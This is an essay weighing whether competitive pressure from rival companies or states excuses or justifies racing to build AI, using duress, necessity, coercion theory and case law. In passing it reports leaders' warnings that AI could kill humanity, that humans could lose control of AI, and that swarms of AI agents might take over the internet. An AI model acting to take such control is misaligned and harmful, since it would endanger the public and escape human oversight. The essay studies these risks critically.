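# Competitive pressure, duress and necessity as excuses for racing to build AI

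## The appeal to rivals, and how a justification differs from an excuse

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems think the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building it quickly. They often explain that they have little choice, because a rival company or state would otherwise get there first. This is the appeal to rivals, the claim that racing is permissible, or at least blameless, because a worse rival would otherwise win. Racing here means developing AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than one would if no rival were doing the same. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have long discussed similar pleas, mainly under the names duress and necessity. Duress is the defence of a person who does wrong because of a threat that nobody could fairly expect them to resist. Necessity is the defence that an act was the lesser of two evils.

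US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the appeal to rivals briefly in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed in an essay that month, writing that if China led in AI, the United States and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this passage to criticise it. Amodei argued that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects escaped the risks, he argued, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

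Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is a call to slow down, but its passage on China limits how far. On Bauschard's reading, companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead. Bessent has also left some room for restraint. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he said the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks, with a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. So the appeal to rivals often limits caution without ruling it out. A developer, meaning an organisation that builds the most capable models, may take care only as long as doing so would not lose it the lead. That still counts as racing, because the developer would go slower without the rival.

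### A rival company or a rival state

In the commercial version of the appeal, the rival is another company, and falling behind means losing customers, staff and influence over how the industry behaves. Amodei makes the argument about influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says the case for founding Anthropic was that a careful company could lower the overall risk from AI, because others would adopt its published safety techniques and would have to match its practices to win recruits. He concedes that this works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He also rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

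Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, and points out that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race." It is preparing to list its shares and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company may well feel pressure from its rivals, but its lead also adds to the pressure on them, and they can cite it as their own reason to hurry.

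In the strategic version, the rival is a state, and the loser could lose military security and perhaps political freedom. This version comes mostly from officials. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the host Ryan Hass played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." In another clip, Bessent put China second and "trailing substantially," which is a little hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no room to pause. In June 2026 Bessent had called China's pulling ahead the "biggest risk" of the technology, according to a report posted on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), and two days later Banks and Representative Brian Mast told a Washington audience that AI would be a key factor in relations with Beijing. Companies use the strategic version too. In an essay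 on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

A company that pleads the commercial version is mostly pleading harm to itself, while one that pleads the strategic version claims to be protecting everybody else. The strategic version is a weaker defence for an individual company than it may appear. Fear of China gives one American company a reason to outrun another only to the extent that their rivalry speeds up the country as a whole. Amodei seems to accept this, since his plan calls for companies within democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this.

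Both sides can also make the same appeal. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would "completely rationally make sense for both sides" to keep pushing. In that case, a Chinese official could repeat Bessent's remark with the names swapped. Amodei distinguishes the two sides because one is authoritarian, so the argument depends mostly on the rival being worse. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks the argument has "an incomplete link chain". It goes from "China might lead" to "China might dominate" with no account of what China would lead in, by how much or for how long.

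### Why racing needs a defence at all

Racing to build AI needs a defence that ordinary commercial competition does not, because some of the people doing it believe AI could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Taken at face value, that amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths, though the figure covers all AI, not just Anthropic's. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei warned in his September essay that within six to twelve months a badly behaved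 swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

The people who would bear these risks have not agreed to them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." A developer can answer that the same people stand to gain a great deal, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An expected benefit counts in judging the act, but it does not replace consent, which is why a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient however good the odds are.

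Bessent's position differs from the researchers'. In the remarks above, he names falling behind as the danger and does not estimate what the technology might do in American hands. The people who most need a defence are those who say both that the technology could kill everyone and that they will keep building it.

### Denial, justification and excuse

Suppose a driver goes through a red light and a cyclist has to jump clear. The driver might respond in three ways. She might deny wrongdoing by saying that the light was green. She might admit the red light but offer a justification, a reason that makes the act right or permissible, all things considered. For example, she might say that a passenger was bleeding badly and every second counted. Thomas Morawetz uses nearly this case in *Justification: Necessity*. Or she might offer an excuse, a reason not to blame someone for an act that remains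 wrong. She might say that she had just heard that her son was in hospital and didn't notice the light. She should have stopped, and hurrying could not help her son, but few people would hold it against her for long.

People who appeal to rivals tend to move between different kinds of argument without saying so. Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The point about safety is a denial, since there is little to defend if the risk is small. The points about authoritarian states and benefits are justifications, because they are offered as reasons why building AI is the better option. "Infeasible" suggests either that one company's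 restraint would make no difference, which philosophers call the replaceability argument, or that nobody can fairly ask for that restraint, which is an excuse.

Bessent's remark has the same mixture. "We can't" implies having no choice, while "Nothing else matters" is a claim about stakes, which only someone with a choice needs to weigh. The word "necessity" invites this confusion, but Morawetz warns that in law it means the person chose the less harmful course, not that they had no choice. Even people under duress still have a choice. As Leo Katz writes in *Excuse: Duress*, a person facing a terrible threat "is not lacking in volition, he is lacking in good choices."

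Hubinger's defence of his employer is closer to an excuse than a justification. He wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" while conceding that the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Trying hard is a reason to think better of somebody, but it does not show that what they are doing is permissible.

### What turns on the difference

Morawetz explains that people who assist a justified act share in the justification and bear no legal blame, while excuses are personal, so someone who helps a person acting under duress may be guilty unless the helper was under duress too. An AI developer has thousands of helpers, including engineers, investors and chip suppliers. If racing is justified as the lesser evil, the justification covers all of them. But if the chief executive's only defense is that nobody could have withstood the pressure, that excuse doesn't cover an engineer with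 offers from safer employers, who would need an excuse of her own.

Whether others may resist an act also depends on whether it is justified or merely excused. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a 1908 Vermont case, a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity gave them a right to moor there, so the owner was liable for turning them away. If the family had merely been excused, the owner would, on the usual view, have kept his right to turn them away, just as a person may fight off an attacker acting under someone else's threats. For a public that wants to obstruct a developer, whether the developer is justified therefore matters much more than whether it is to blame.

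Someone who causes damage may have to pay for it even if the act was justified. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, decided in Minnesota in 1910, a steamship's crew kept the ship tied to a dock through a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The judges thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A justified actor may thus owe money without owing an apology, at least in the sense of an admission of wrong, while an excused actor owes the apology as well. Similarly, an AI developer with a perfect lesser-evil argument might still have to pay for, say, a runaway cyberattack, though after an extinction nobody would be left to receive payment.

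### The conditions of each defence

No AI developer has pleaded duress or necessity in court for racing, and racing is not in itself a crime. The doctrines are useful here as moral reasoning that has been tested in practice. Judges had to apply them to real defendants who had reason to exaggerate the pressure on them, and many of the conditions exist because somebody tried a plea that would have excused far too much. The doctrines fit AI racing imperfectly, because a criminal court judges one person's finished act, while developers and officials who appeal to rivals are deciding what to do next. This difference matters because Morawetz suggests that necessity is easiest to defend as a rule for courts judging after the event, since people who knew in advance that they could rely on it might weigh the evils badly or abuse it.

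The lists below start from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have copied in part. English judges developed their versions case by case. The first three conditions for duress come from section 2.09(1), the Code's main provision on duress, and the others come from elsewhere in the Code or from the common law.

1. Somebody used or threatened unlawful force against the defendant or another person. English courts want a threat of death or serious injury, aimed at the defendant, close family or someone for whose safety the defendant would reasonably feel responsible. Since the 1980s they have also accepted duress of circumstances, in which the danger comes from a situation and nobody has demanded the crime.
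2. The threat caused the act. Someone who would have done it anyway was not coerced.
3. "[A] person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist." Katz notes that size, strength, age and health count as part of the situation, while a timid temperament does not.
4. The threat was close at hand and there was no reasonable way to escape it. Section 2.09 has no separate rule to this effect, but English law does, and so do many American states. The Massachusetts jury instruction *Duress* (2017) speaks of a "present and immediate" threat and rules out the defence for anyone with a reasonable opportunity to escape.
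5. The defendant had not recklessly got into a situation where such threats were likely, for example by joining a gang. This comes from section 2.09(2).
6. The crime is one that duress can excuse. The Code excludes none. English law excludes murder, and the Australian Attorney-General's Department describes the common-law rule in the same terms.

For necessity, which the Code calls a choice of evils, section 3.02(1) supplies the first three conditions.

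1. The defendant believed that the act was necessary to avoid harm to themselves or someone else. The plea fails if they knew of a less harmful way to do it.
2. The harm avoided was greater than the harm that the broken law exists to prevent. The defendant's own weighing does not settle this. In Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), a textbook by Joshua Dressler, the point is explicit: the judge or jury decides which harm was the lesser.
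3. Lawmakers had not already dealt with the situation, either by writing a specific rule for it or by plainly meaning to shut the defence out.
4. The defendant had not brought the emergency about, or misjudged it, through recklessness or negligence. Under section 3.02(2) such a person loses the defence only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough.
5. The harm was imminent. The Code leaves this out. New York's version has it, and so does Hawaii's, in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils*, which otherwise follows the Code closely.

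English judges have been warier of necessity. The leading modern case is *Re A* (2000), in which the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins even though the operation would kill the weaker girl. Lord Justice Brooke relied on a test from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the evil it inflicts must not be disproportionate to the evil it avoids.

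Neither duress nor necessity includes the other's central test. Under the Code, a coerced person can have a defence even if they did the greater evil. Someone who pleads necessity need not have felt any pressure or had anything personal to lose. An appeal to rivals can therefore fail as one defence and succeed as the other. Citing high stakes, as in necessity, and helplessness, as in duress, does not by itself meet the conditions of either.

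### Where lawyers disagree about the labels

Most American writers class duress as an excuse. Dressler defended that view in *Exegesis of the Law of Duress* (1989), arguing that the coerced person does wrong but lacked a fair opportunity to act lawfully. Katz gives reasons that support it. If duress covered only people who did the right thing, it would add nothing to the choice-of-evils defence. It can also cover people who plainly did wrong, such as someone who helps to kill several others to save himself. Our reaction to them is closer to pity than to approval.

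Peter Westen and James Mangiafico took the other side in *The Criminal Defense of Duress* (2003), whose subtitle calls the defence a justification and not an excuse. They draw on the standard of reasonable firmness. If the law requires people to be as firm as a reasonable person, a defendant who was that firm has done all it required, and it is hard to say what remains to be excused. Some official explanations of the defence sound similar. According to the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the penal law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. The Model Penal Code commentary, as quoted in Carolina Academic Press' textbook, calls it "hypocritical" to hold a defendant to a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could meet themselves.

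Meeting a fair standard of resistance might make an act permissible, or it might only make blame unfair. The second view, which treats it as an excuse, seems better for the cases that matter here, where the act harms outsiders. A father who helps to plant a bomb because kidnappers are holding his daughter may have resisted as firmly as anyone could ask, but he has still wronged the people near the bomb. Anyone who calls his act justified would still have to accept that the permission is personal to him, because it rests on his special tie to his daughter. It would not give strangers a reason to help him, or give the people near the bomb a reason to let him go ahead.

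In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), Canada's Supreme Court accepted necessity as a defence, but only as an excuse. A crew carrying more than thirty tons of cannabis from Colombia towards Alaska ran into engine trouble and bad weather, put in on the coast of Vancouver Island and unloaded the cargo. They said that they had never meant to enter Canada and had done so to save the ship and themselves. Justice Dickson, writing for the majority, thought that treating necessity as a justification would invite judges to decide whether breaking a law had been good policy. He based the defence on what he called moral involuntariness, meaning that the act was wrong but a reasonable person in that peril had no real alternative. He required an urgent and imminent danger, no reasonable legal way out, and a harm in proportion to the one avoided. Justice Wilson agreed with the result but wanted to leave room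 for necessity as a justification where a person had broken the law to fulfil a conflicting legal duty. Under Dickson's approach, the comparison between a Chinese and an American lead would still count as a check on proportion, but a developer would also have to show that no one could reasonably expect it to stop.

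## Whether competitive pressure counts as coercion

Developers who say they cannot stop because of their rivals imply that someone is forcing them to continue. That could be their investors, their competitors, their own government or a hostile state, and each puts pressure on them in a different way. Most philosophers who write on coercion would count only some of these as possible coercers.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is running out of money. Its main investors tell the chief executive that they will put in nothing more unless the next model ships by 1 March, although the safety team wants until June to finish testing. The company ships on 1 March, and the model later harms people who never used it. Can the company say that its investors coerced it?

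### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions, which come down to these. P coerces Q out of doing A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than leaving it undone.
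3. Q finds this credible.
4. Q does not do A, and part of the reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Here A is delaying the launch, and the investors seem to meet every condition. So does a hospital that will buy the model only if it arrives by 1 March, but few people think customers coerce their suppliers by setting deadlines. Nozick therefore needed to distinguish threats from offers. A threat, unlike an offer, would leave the recipient worse off than a baseline, which he described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events."

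Whether the investors are making an offer or a threat depends a lot on what they already owed. If the money is new, the company has no claim to it, and the investors are making an offer with a deadline. If they had signed a contract to pay the next instalment on 1 March whatever happened, and now say they will withhold it, they are making a threat.

In a more awkward, intermediate case, the investors have funded every round for five years without conditions but never promised to continue. The company could predict the money but had no right to it. Nozick saw that what people can predict may differ from what they are entitled to. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick's solution was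 to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which correctly makes the owner's proposal a threat. But it also lets the company choose the baseline on which the money keeps coming, so investors who merely change their minds would count as having threatened it.

That seems too generous. Harry Frankfurt had a similar worry about using the normal course of events to judge whether someone has been coerced. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates the worry with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a worse offer, not threatened them.

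### Whether the pressure was wrongful, and what it entitles one to do

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which draws on American court decisions about contracts, blackmail and plea bargains, sets two tests for coercion. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the person making it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer allowed for baselines other than how well off the recipient ought to be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out, but he thought that questions about responsibility need a moral baseline.

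Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) explains the appeal of this view with two pharmacists. A private pharmacist charges $50 for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. A corrupt public pharmacist, who is paid to give the medicine out free, demands a $50 bribe. The customer has little choice and loses $50 in both cases, but only the bribe looks like coercion, because the customer already had a right to the public pharmacist's medicine. Investors who decline to put in new money are like the private pharmacist.

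If the investors threatened to break a funding contract, the proposal would be wrongful, but the company would still have to show that it had no reasonable choice. Perhaps it could have found other investors, trained a smaller model or sold part of the business. It also matters what the company did when it gave in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the example of someone who must either kill a person or have their flowers trampled, and who may not kill. Someone who must damage a car or lose an arm may damage the car. So the company might have good grounds for cancelling any agreement it signed under pressure from the investors and still have been wrong to release a half-tested model to the public. When a technology might kill people on a large scale, justifying its release is harder than proving that the investors behaved badly.

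In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz was interested in how coercion affects autonomy, which he understood as being part author of one's own life. According to Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, coercion for Raz subjects one person's will to another's. Two farmers might face the same bad options, one because a neighbour deliberately closed off the rest and the other because of a drought. The neighbour has invaded the first farmer's autonomy, but the drought has not necessarily invaded the second's. On this view, the investors come closer to coercing the company than a falling market would, because they intend to make it decide as they wish.

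But Raz also held that a person is "forced" to act only if the situation justifies or excuses what they do. The company therefore can't excuse itself by claiming it was forced, because the claim is true only if it already has a justification or excuse. One excuse Raz recognised is acting to preserve the life one has, which is why a threat to break a pianist's fingers is so serious even if he could live well without the piano. A founder may feel much the same about her company, though the company itself has no life of this kind to lose. But Raz limited the excuse to lives that are worth having and not immoral, so it would be hard to use for a career that had come to depend on endangering strangers.

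Whether pressure counts as coercion also depends on what is being demanded. Burra compares a boss who says "come to work on time or I'll fire you" with one who threatens to fire an employee for refusing to sleep with him. The penalty is the same, but Burra argues that bosses have the power to fire people for reasons connected with the job, and the second boss is using it for something else. By the same reasoning, investors use their power for roughly its intended purpose when they press for an earlier launch, but not when they tell the company to hide bad test results from a regulator.

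Some philosophers think coercion is not essentially about rights, and their accounts might give a developer a stronger claim of coercion. Joel Feinberg measured the pressure on the person's will, and a company weeks from bankruptcy is under pressure. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a very tempting offer can exert as much pressure as a threat. The prospect of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has advertised might then be as coercive as the fear of ruin, and hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse. David Zimmerman thought an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better. For example, an employer coerces a destitute islander if he offers her a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. Investors who had quietly warned other funds away from the company would be in a similar position.

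Garnett suggests that "coercion" can mean either a wrong that can support an excuse or the bad condition of having to live under somebody else's will. A chief executive who must clear every launch date with people interested mainly in returns may well suffer from coercion in the second sense. That is a reason to change how AI companies raise money, but it does little to reduce her blame for harming outsiders.

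### Why a competitor is an unlikely coercer

A competitor usually releases a better model and draws customers away without making the developer any proposal. Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or a group to do the coercing, so circumstances alone are not enough, although people do speak of being coerced by the market. Losing customers also does not normally violate a company's rights, because no company owns its market share. A competitor could wrong a developer by stealing its code or sabotaging its data centres, but this would be coercion only if the competitor did it to make the developer act in a certain way.

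Competitors also differ from coercers in what they want. The Stanford entry quotes Gideon Yaffe's observation that coercers "track" compliance, meaning that if one threat fails they will look for another, because they want the victim to do the act. OpenAI does not want Anthropic to ship sooner, and would presumably be pleased if Anthropic paused for a few months. A developer that races is doing what its competitor least wants, which is very nearly the opposite of giving in to a coercer.

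The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies as seeing themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That may be a fair description of their predicament, but in the original story a prosecutor sets the terms in order to get confessions. No one sets terms for the AI companies in this way, except perhaps their investors.

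### Hard bargaining and economic duress

Courts have had to distinguish pressure from coercion in contract disputes, where a party who signed under economic duress can escape the agreement. In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council in London, the Pao family had agreed to exchange shares in a company that owned a building for shares in the Laus' company. They then refused to complete the deal unless the Laus guaranteed them against a fall in the price of their new shares. The Laus could have sued, but they worried about delay and about public confidence in their company, judged the risk of a fall to be small, and signed. When the price fell, they pleaded duress and lost. The judges found commercial pressure but no coercion of the will. They considered it relevant whether a party had protested, had an alternative such as a lawsuit, had independent advice,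 and had tried to get out of the contract afterwards.

*Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021) is closer to the investor case, because the airline threatened only what it had a right to do. Times Travel was a small agency that depended almost entirely on selling the airline's tickets. The airline gave lawful notice to end its contract, cut its allocation of tickets from 300 to 60 a fortnight, and offered a new contract on condition that the agency drop its claims for unpaid commission. The agency signed to stay in business. The UK Supreme Court held that this was not duress. A claimant has to show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused them to sign, and that they had no reasonable alternative. A threat to do something lawful can count as illegitimate pressure, but only rarely. Lord Hodge, for the majority, said courts had accepted this where someone exploits knowledge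 of a crime, and where someone has used reprehensible means to manoeuvre the other party into a weak position.

On this approach, a company can face ruin and still have no claim of economic duress. Investors who hold back new money are bargaining hard. If they threatened to break a contract, the company would have a better case, though *Pao On* suggests that it might still lose if its board took advice and weighed the risks calmly before signing. Winning would only free the company from its bargain with the investors, and would not excuse harm to a bystander.

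The criminal defence, which does concern harm to bystanders, is much narrower. English judges have long refused to accept a threat to property as duress. Alexander M'Growther, who joined the Jacobite rebellion of 1745, said that the Duke of Perth had threatened to burn his tenants' houses and drive off their cattle. The court held in 1746 that the threat did not excuse him.

In *R v Cole* (1994), a man robbed building societies to repay a moneylender who had threatened him and his family with violence. His plea of duress by threats failed because the moneylender had demanded money but never told him to commit robbery. Nozick similarly asked whether someone who coerces you into an end also coerces you into the means you choose. Investors who tell a company to ship by 1 March may not have told it to skip the tests, and the company might have met the date with a less powerful model.

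### Danger without a demand

Developers can reply that the lack of a demand does not matter if the danger is real, and plead duress of circumstances instead. In *R v Conway* (1988), a driver fled recklessly from two men running towards his car. They were plain-clothes police officers, but his passenger had recently escaped a shotgun attack, and he and the passenger feared another. The Court of Appeal held that he could plead duress even though nobody had used threats to make him drive. In *R v Martin* (1989), it allowed the same defence to a disqualified driver who said that his wife would kill herself unless he drove her son to work.

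The danger can also come from a hostile state. In *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998), men had hijacked an aeroplane because they feared that the Iraqi authorities would kill them, and the Court of Appeal held that a jury should have heard their defence. If a Chinese lead in AI would let Beijing threaten American lives, a developer who cites that lead as an excuse for racing is at least pointing to the kind of danger this defence covers, but the danger must also be imminent and the response proportionate.

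The reply has limits. Lord Justice Woolf said in *Conway* that duress of circumstances is subject to the same restrictions as duress by threats, so losing money or market share still does not count, and neither does danger to people for whom the defendant could not reasonably feel responsible. A race also differs from the usual natural emergency, as the Stanford entry's comparison of coercion with bad weather helps to show. People who apply pressure may apply more of it if they learn that yielding carries no blame, whereas a storm is unaffected by how courts treat sailors. Rivals respond to each other in much the same way as people who apply pressure. If each developer can cite the other's speed as an excuse, neither has much reason to slow down, and the danger they both cite will grow.

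How well the reply works depends on who makes it. Commercial danger gives a company no defence, because a company has no body to injure and its staff and technology usually end up elsewhere if it goes bankrupt. It could point to the military danger to its staff and their families, but nobody has made it responsible for defending the country. It would also have to show that this danger caused its decision to race. That may be difficult for Anthropic or OpenAI, since the Council on Foreign Relations reports that both were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars.

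A chief executive can be physically harmed, but investors threaten her job and fortune, and duress in criminal law does not cover those threats. She may also have more choice than she admits. Sam Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing, so the market had left him some choice. The military danger might reach her and her children, but it would also reach everyone else. If a general fear for one's country were enough, a shopkeeper who stole computer chips and gave them to an American laboratory could plead duress.

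Of the four, an employee is the most likely to face an explicit demand, such as to work on the launch or leave. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* says that, on recent theories of coercion, it is demonstrably false that employers coerce workers into accepting jobs. On Wertheimer's account, threatening to fire someone for refusing ordinary duties is not coercive either. But a demand that she sign off tests she had not run would be wrongful, and if her right to stay in the country depended on her job, many people would blame her less for giving in. Criminal duress would still not apply, because it requires a threat of death or injury. Fear of a Chinese lead excuses her no more than it excuses the chief executive, and she has less influence over who wins.

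A state has the best case for calling competitive pressure coercion, because its job is to protect its people's lives and a hostile power's military lead could endanger them. Commercial losses alone would not be enough. China has not demanded that the United States race and, like a competing company, would presumably prefer the Americans to go slowly. The state therefore has to argue that circumstances, rather than a demand, coerced it. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, estimated the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On that estimate, the danger to the United States would come from losing a lead it still has.

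Excusing a state for giving in to pressure also seems odd. Duress excuses people because they acted out of fear, but a government deciding on AI policy has months to think and thousands of advisers. If a government is right to race, that is probably because racing is the lesser evil, which would be a justification rather than an excuse.

### The White House's reply

On 20 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News that developers who thought their technology unsafe could simply stop and did not need anyone to force them, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's. He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before. A week earlier, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reports in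 *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

Kratsios's remark is good evidence that Washington was not coercing the companies into racing, because he attached no penalty to stopping. President Trump plainly wanted them to keep going, and had said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But on Nozick's account, a president's preference is not a threat unless he says what will happen to those who ignore it.

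The remark does not show that a company could stop without losing much, or that stopping would make anyone safer. The chief executives wanted their competitors to slow down too, and some of them had asked for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide it. Each company was free to stop, but it could not make the others stop. Kratsios's point also does not defeat a plea of duress of circumstances, since nobody was forcing Conway to drive away either.

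*Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) observes that all the companies were still building what they said they feared. This alone does not show whether they were unable to stop or unwilling to. But Kratsios's invitation to stop weakens any single American company's claim that it must race to keep China from winning. A White House determined to win the race would be unlikely to tell a company to stop if that company's withdrawal would lose it. Kratsios may not have expected any company to accept. If he meant the invitation, he presumably thought that the remaining companies could keep the country ahead.

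## Whether racing can be the lesser evil

A developer that nobody is coercing can still argue that racing would do less harm than stopping. If that is right, racing is permissible and the developer needs no excuse. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A rival will build the technology whether or not the developer does.
2. The rival's version would be worse, because it would be less safe or because the rival would put it to worse uses.
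3. Racing makes it less likely that the rival gets there first.
4. The harm that this averts is greater than the harm that racing risks.
5. No legal or moral rule forbids the trade.

The third premise is fairly safe, since a developer that stops cannot win. The others all need defending.

### The claim that somebody else would build it anyway

The first premise is a version of the replaceability argument. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that if he turns the job down, someone else will take it. Glover cared about consequences and took this argument seriously, but he thought people who rely on it tend to overlook side effects, such as the influence one person's refusal has on others.

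He also showed that many people can together do serious harm even when each person's share is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. An engineer whose work brings a dangerous model forward by an hour is in much the same position as each bandit.

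Derek Parfit raised a related objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Two AI companies that each cite the other as an excuse for racing look rather like the two shooters.

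A careful developer will object that it is not simply firing a second bullet, because its AI would be safer than the rival's. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons, but he learns that if he refuses a job making them, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that George might still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Even if George should accept, his case differs from an AI developer's. The main reason for him to take the job is that he can work slowly. A developer that works slowly loses the race, so it has to do the dangerous work well.

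The first two premises are also in tension. If the developer were fully replaceable, its racing would change nothing and so avert no harm. The developer therefore has to argue that somebody will certainly build the technology but the risks depend on who does. Once it admits that its conduct affects the risks, it has to count all the effects, including any on how carefully the rival works.

### A worked example

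Suppose the race is between a careful developer and a less careful rival. If the developer wins, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, meaning that everybody dies or humans permanently lose control of AI. If the rival wins, the chance is 20%. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the total risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%.

If the developer abstains, the rival wins, so whether racing is better depends on how the rival then behaves. If the rival carries on as before, the risk is 20%, and racing is better by five percentage points, or about 400 million fewer expected deaths in a world of about eight billion people. But a rival with nobody close behind it might spend longer on testing. If that lowered its risk below 15%, abstaining would be better. At 12%, for example, abstaining would be better by three points.

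More generally, let *p* be the developer's chance of winning, *a* the risk if it wins and *b* the risk if the rival wins a race. Racing is safer only if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is less than the risk from the rival when it has no competitor. The break-even point drops to 12.5% if the developer has a three-in-four chance of winning and rises to 17.5% if it has a one-in-four chance, so a developer that is far behind has a weaker argument for racing than one in the lead.

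The developer's 10% must also be its risk while racing, and a company that says it is careful may be thinking of how it works when nobody is hurrying it. If its risk in a race is 16%, the total is 18%, and racing is worse unless the rival's risk without competition would be above 18%.

### When nobody knows the rival's risk

Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how dangerous a rival's AI would be if the rival had no competitor, so it is unclear whether racing is safer than not racing.

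One response is to guess a range for the rival's risk without competition and take the average. If the risk could be anything from 12% to 20%, with each value equally likely, the average is 16% and racing is safer by one percentage point. If the range is 10% to 18%, the average is 14% and abstaining is safer by one point. It is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing one range over the other, so the expected value depends mostly on the guess.

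Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help much either, since catastrophe is the worst outcome whether or not the developer races. One could instead compare the highest risk of catastrophe that each option might carry. If racing carries a 15% risk and abstaining might carry 20%, this comparison favours racing. But the developer's 10% estimate of its own risk is also a guess. If the true figure could be as high as 30%, racing could carry a 25% risk, and the comparison would favour abstaining.

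The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending humanity. His argument has some force if holding back removes the risk. But cancelling the American test would have removed it only if the Germans never tested a bomb of their own. Likewise, a developer that abstains from building dangerous AI removes the risk only if no other developer builds it.

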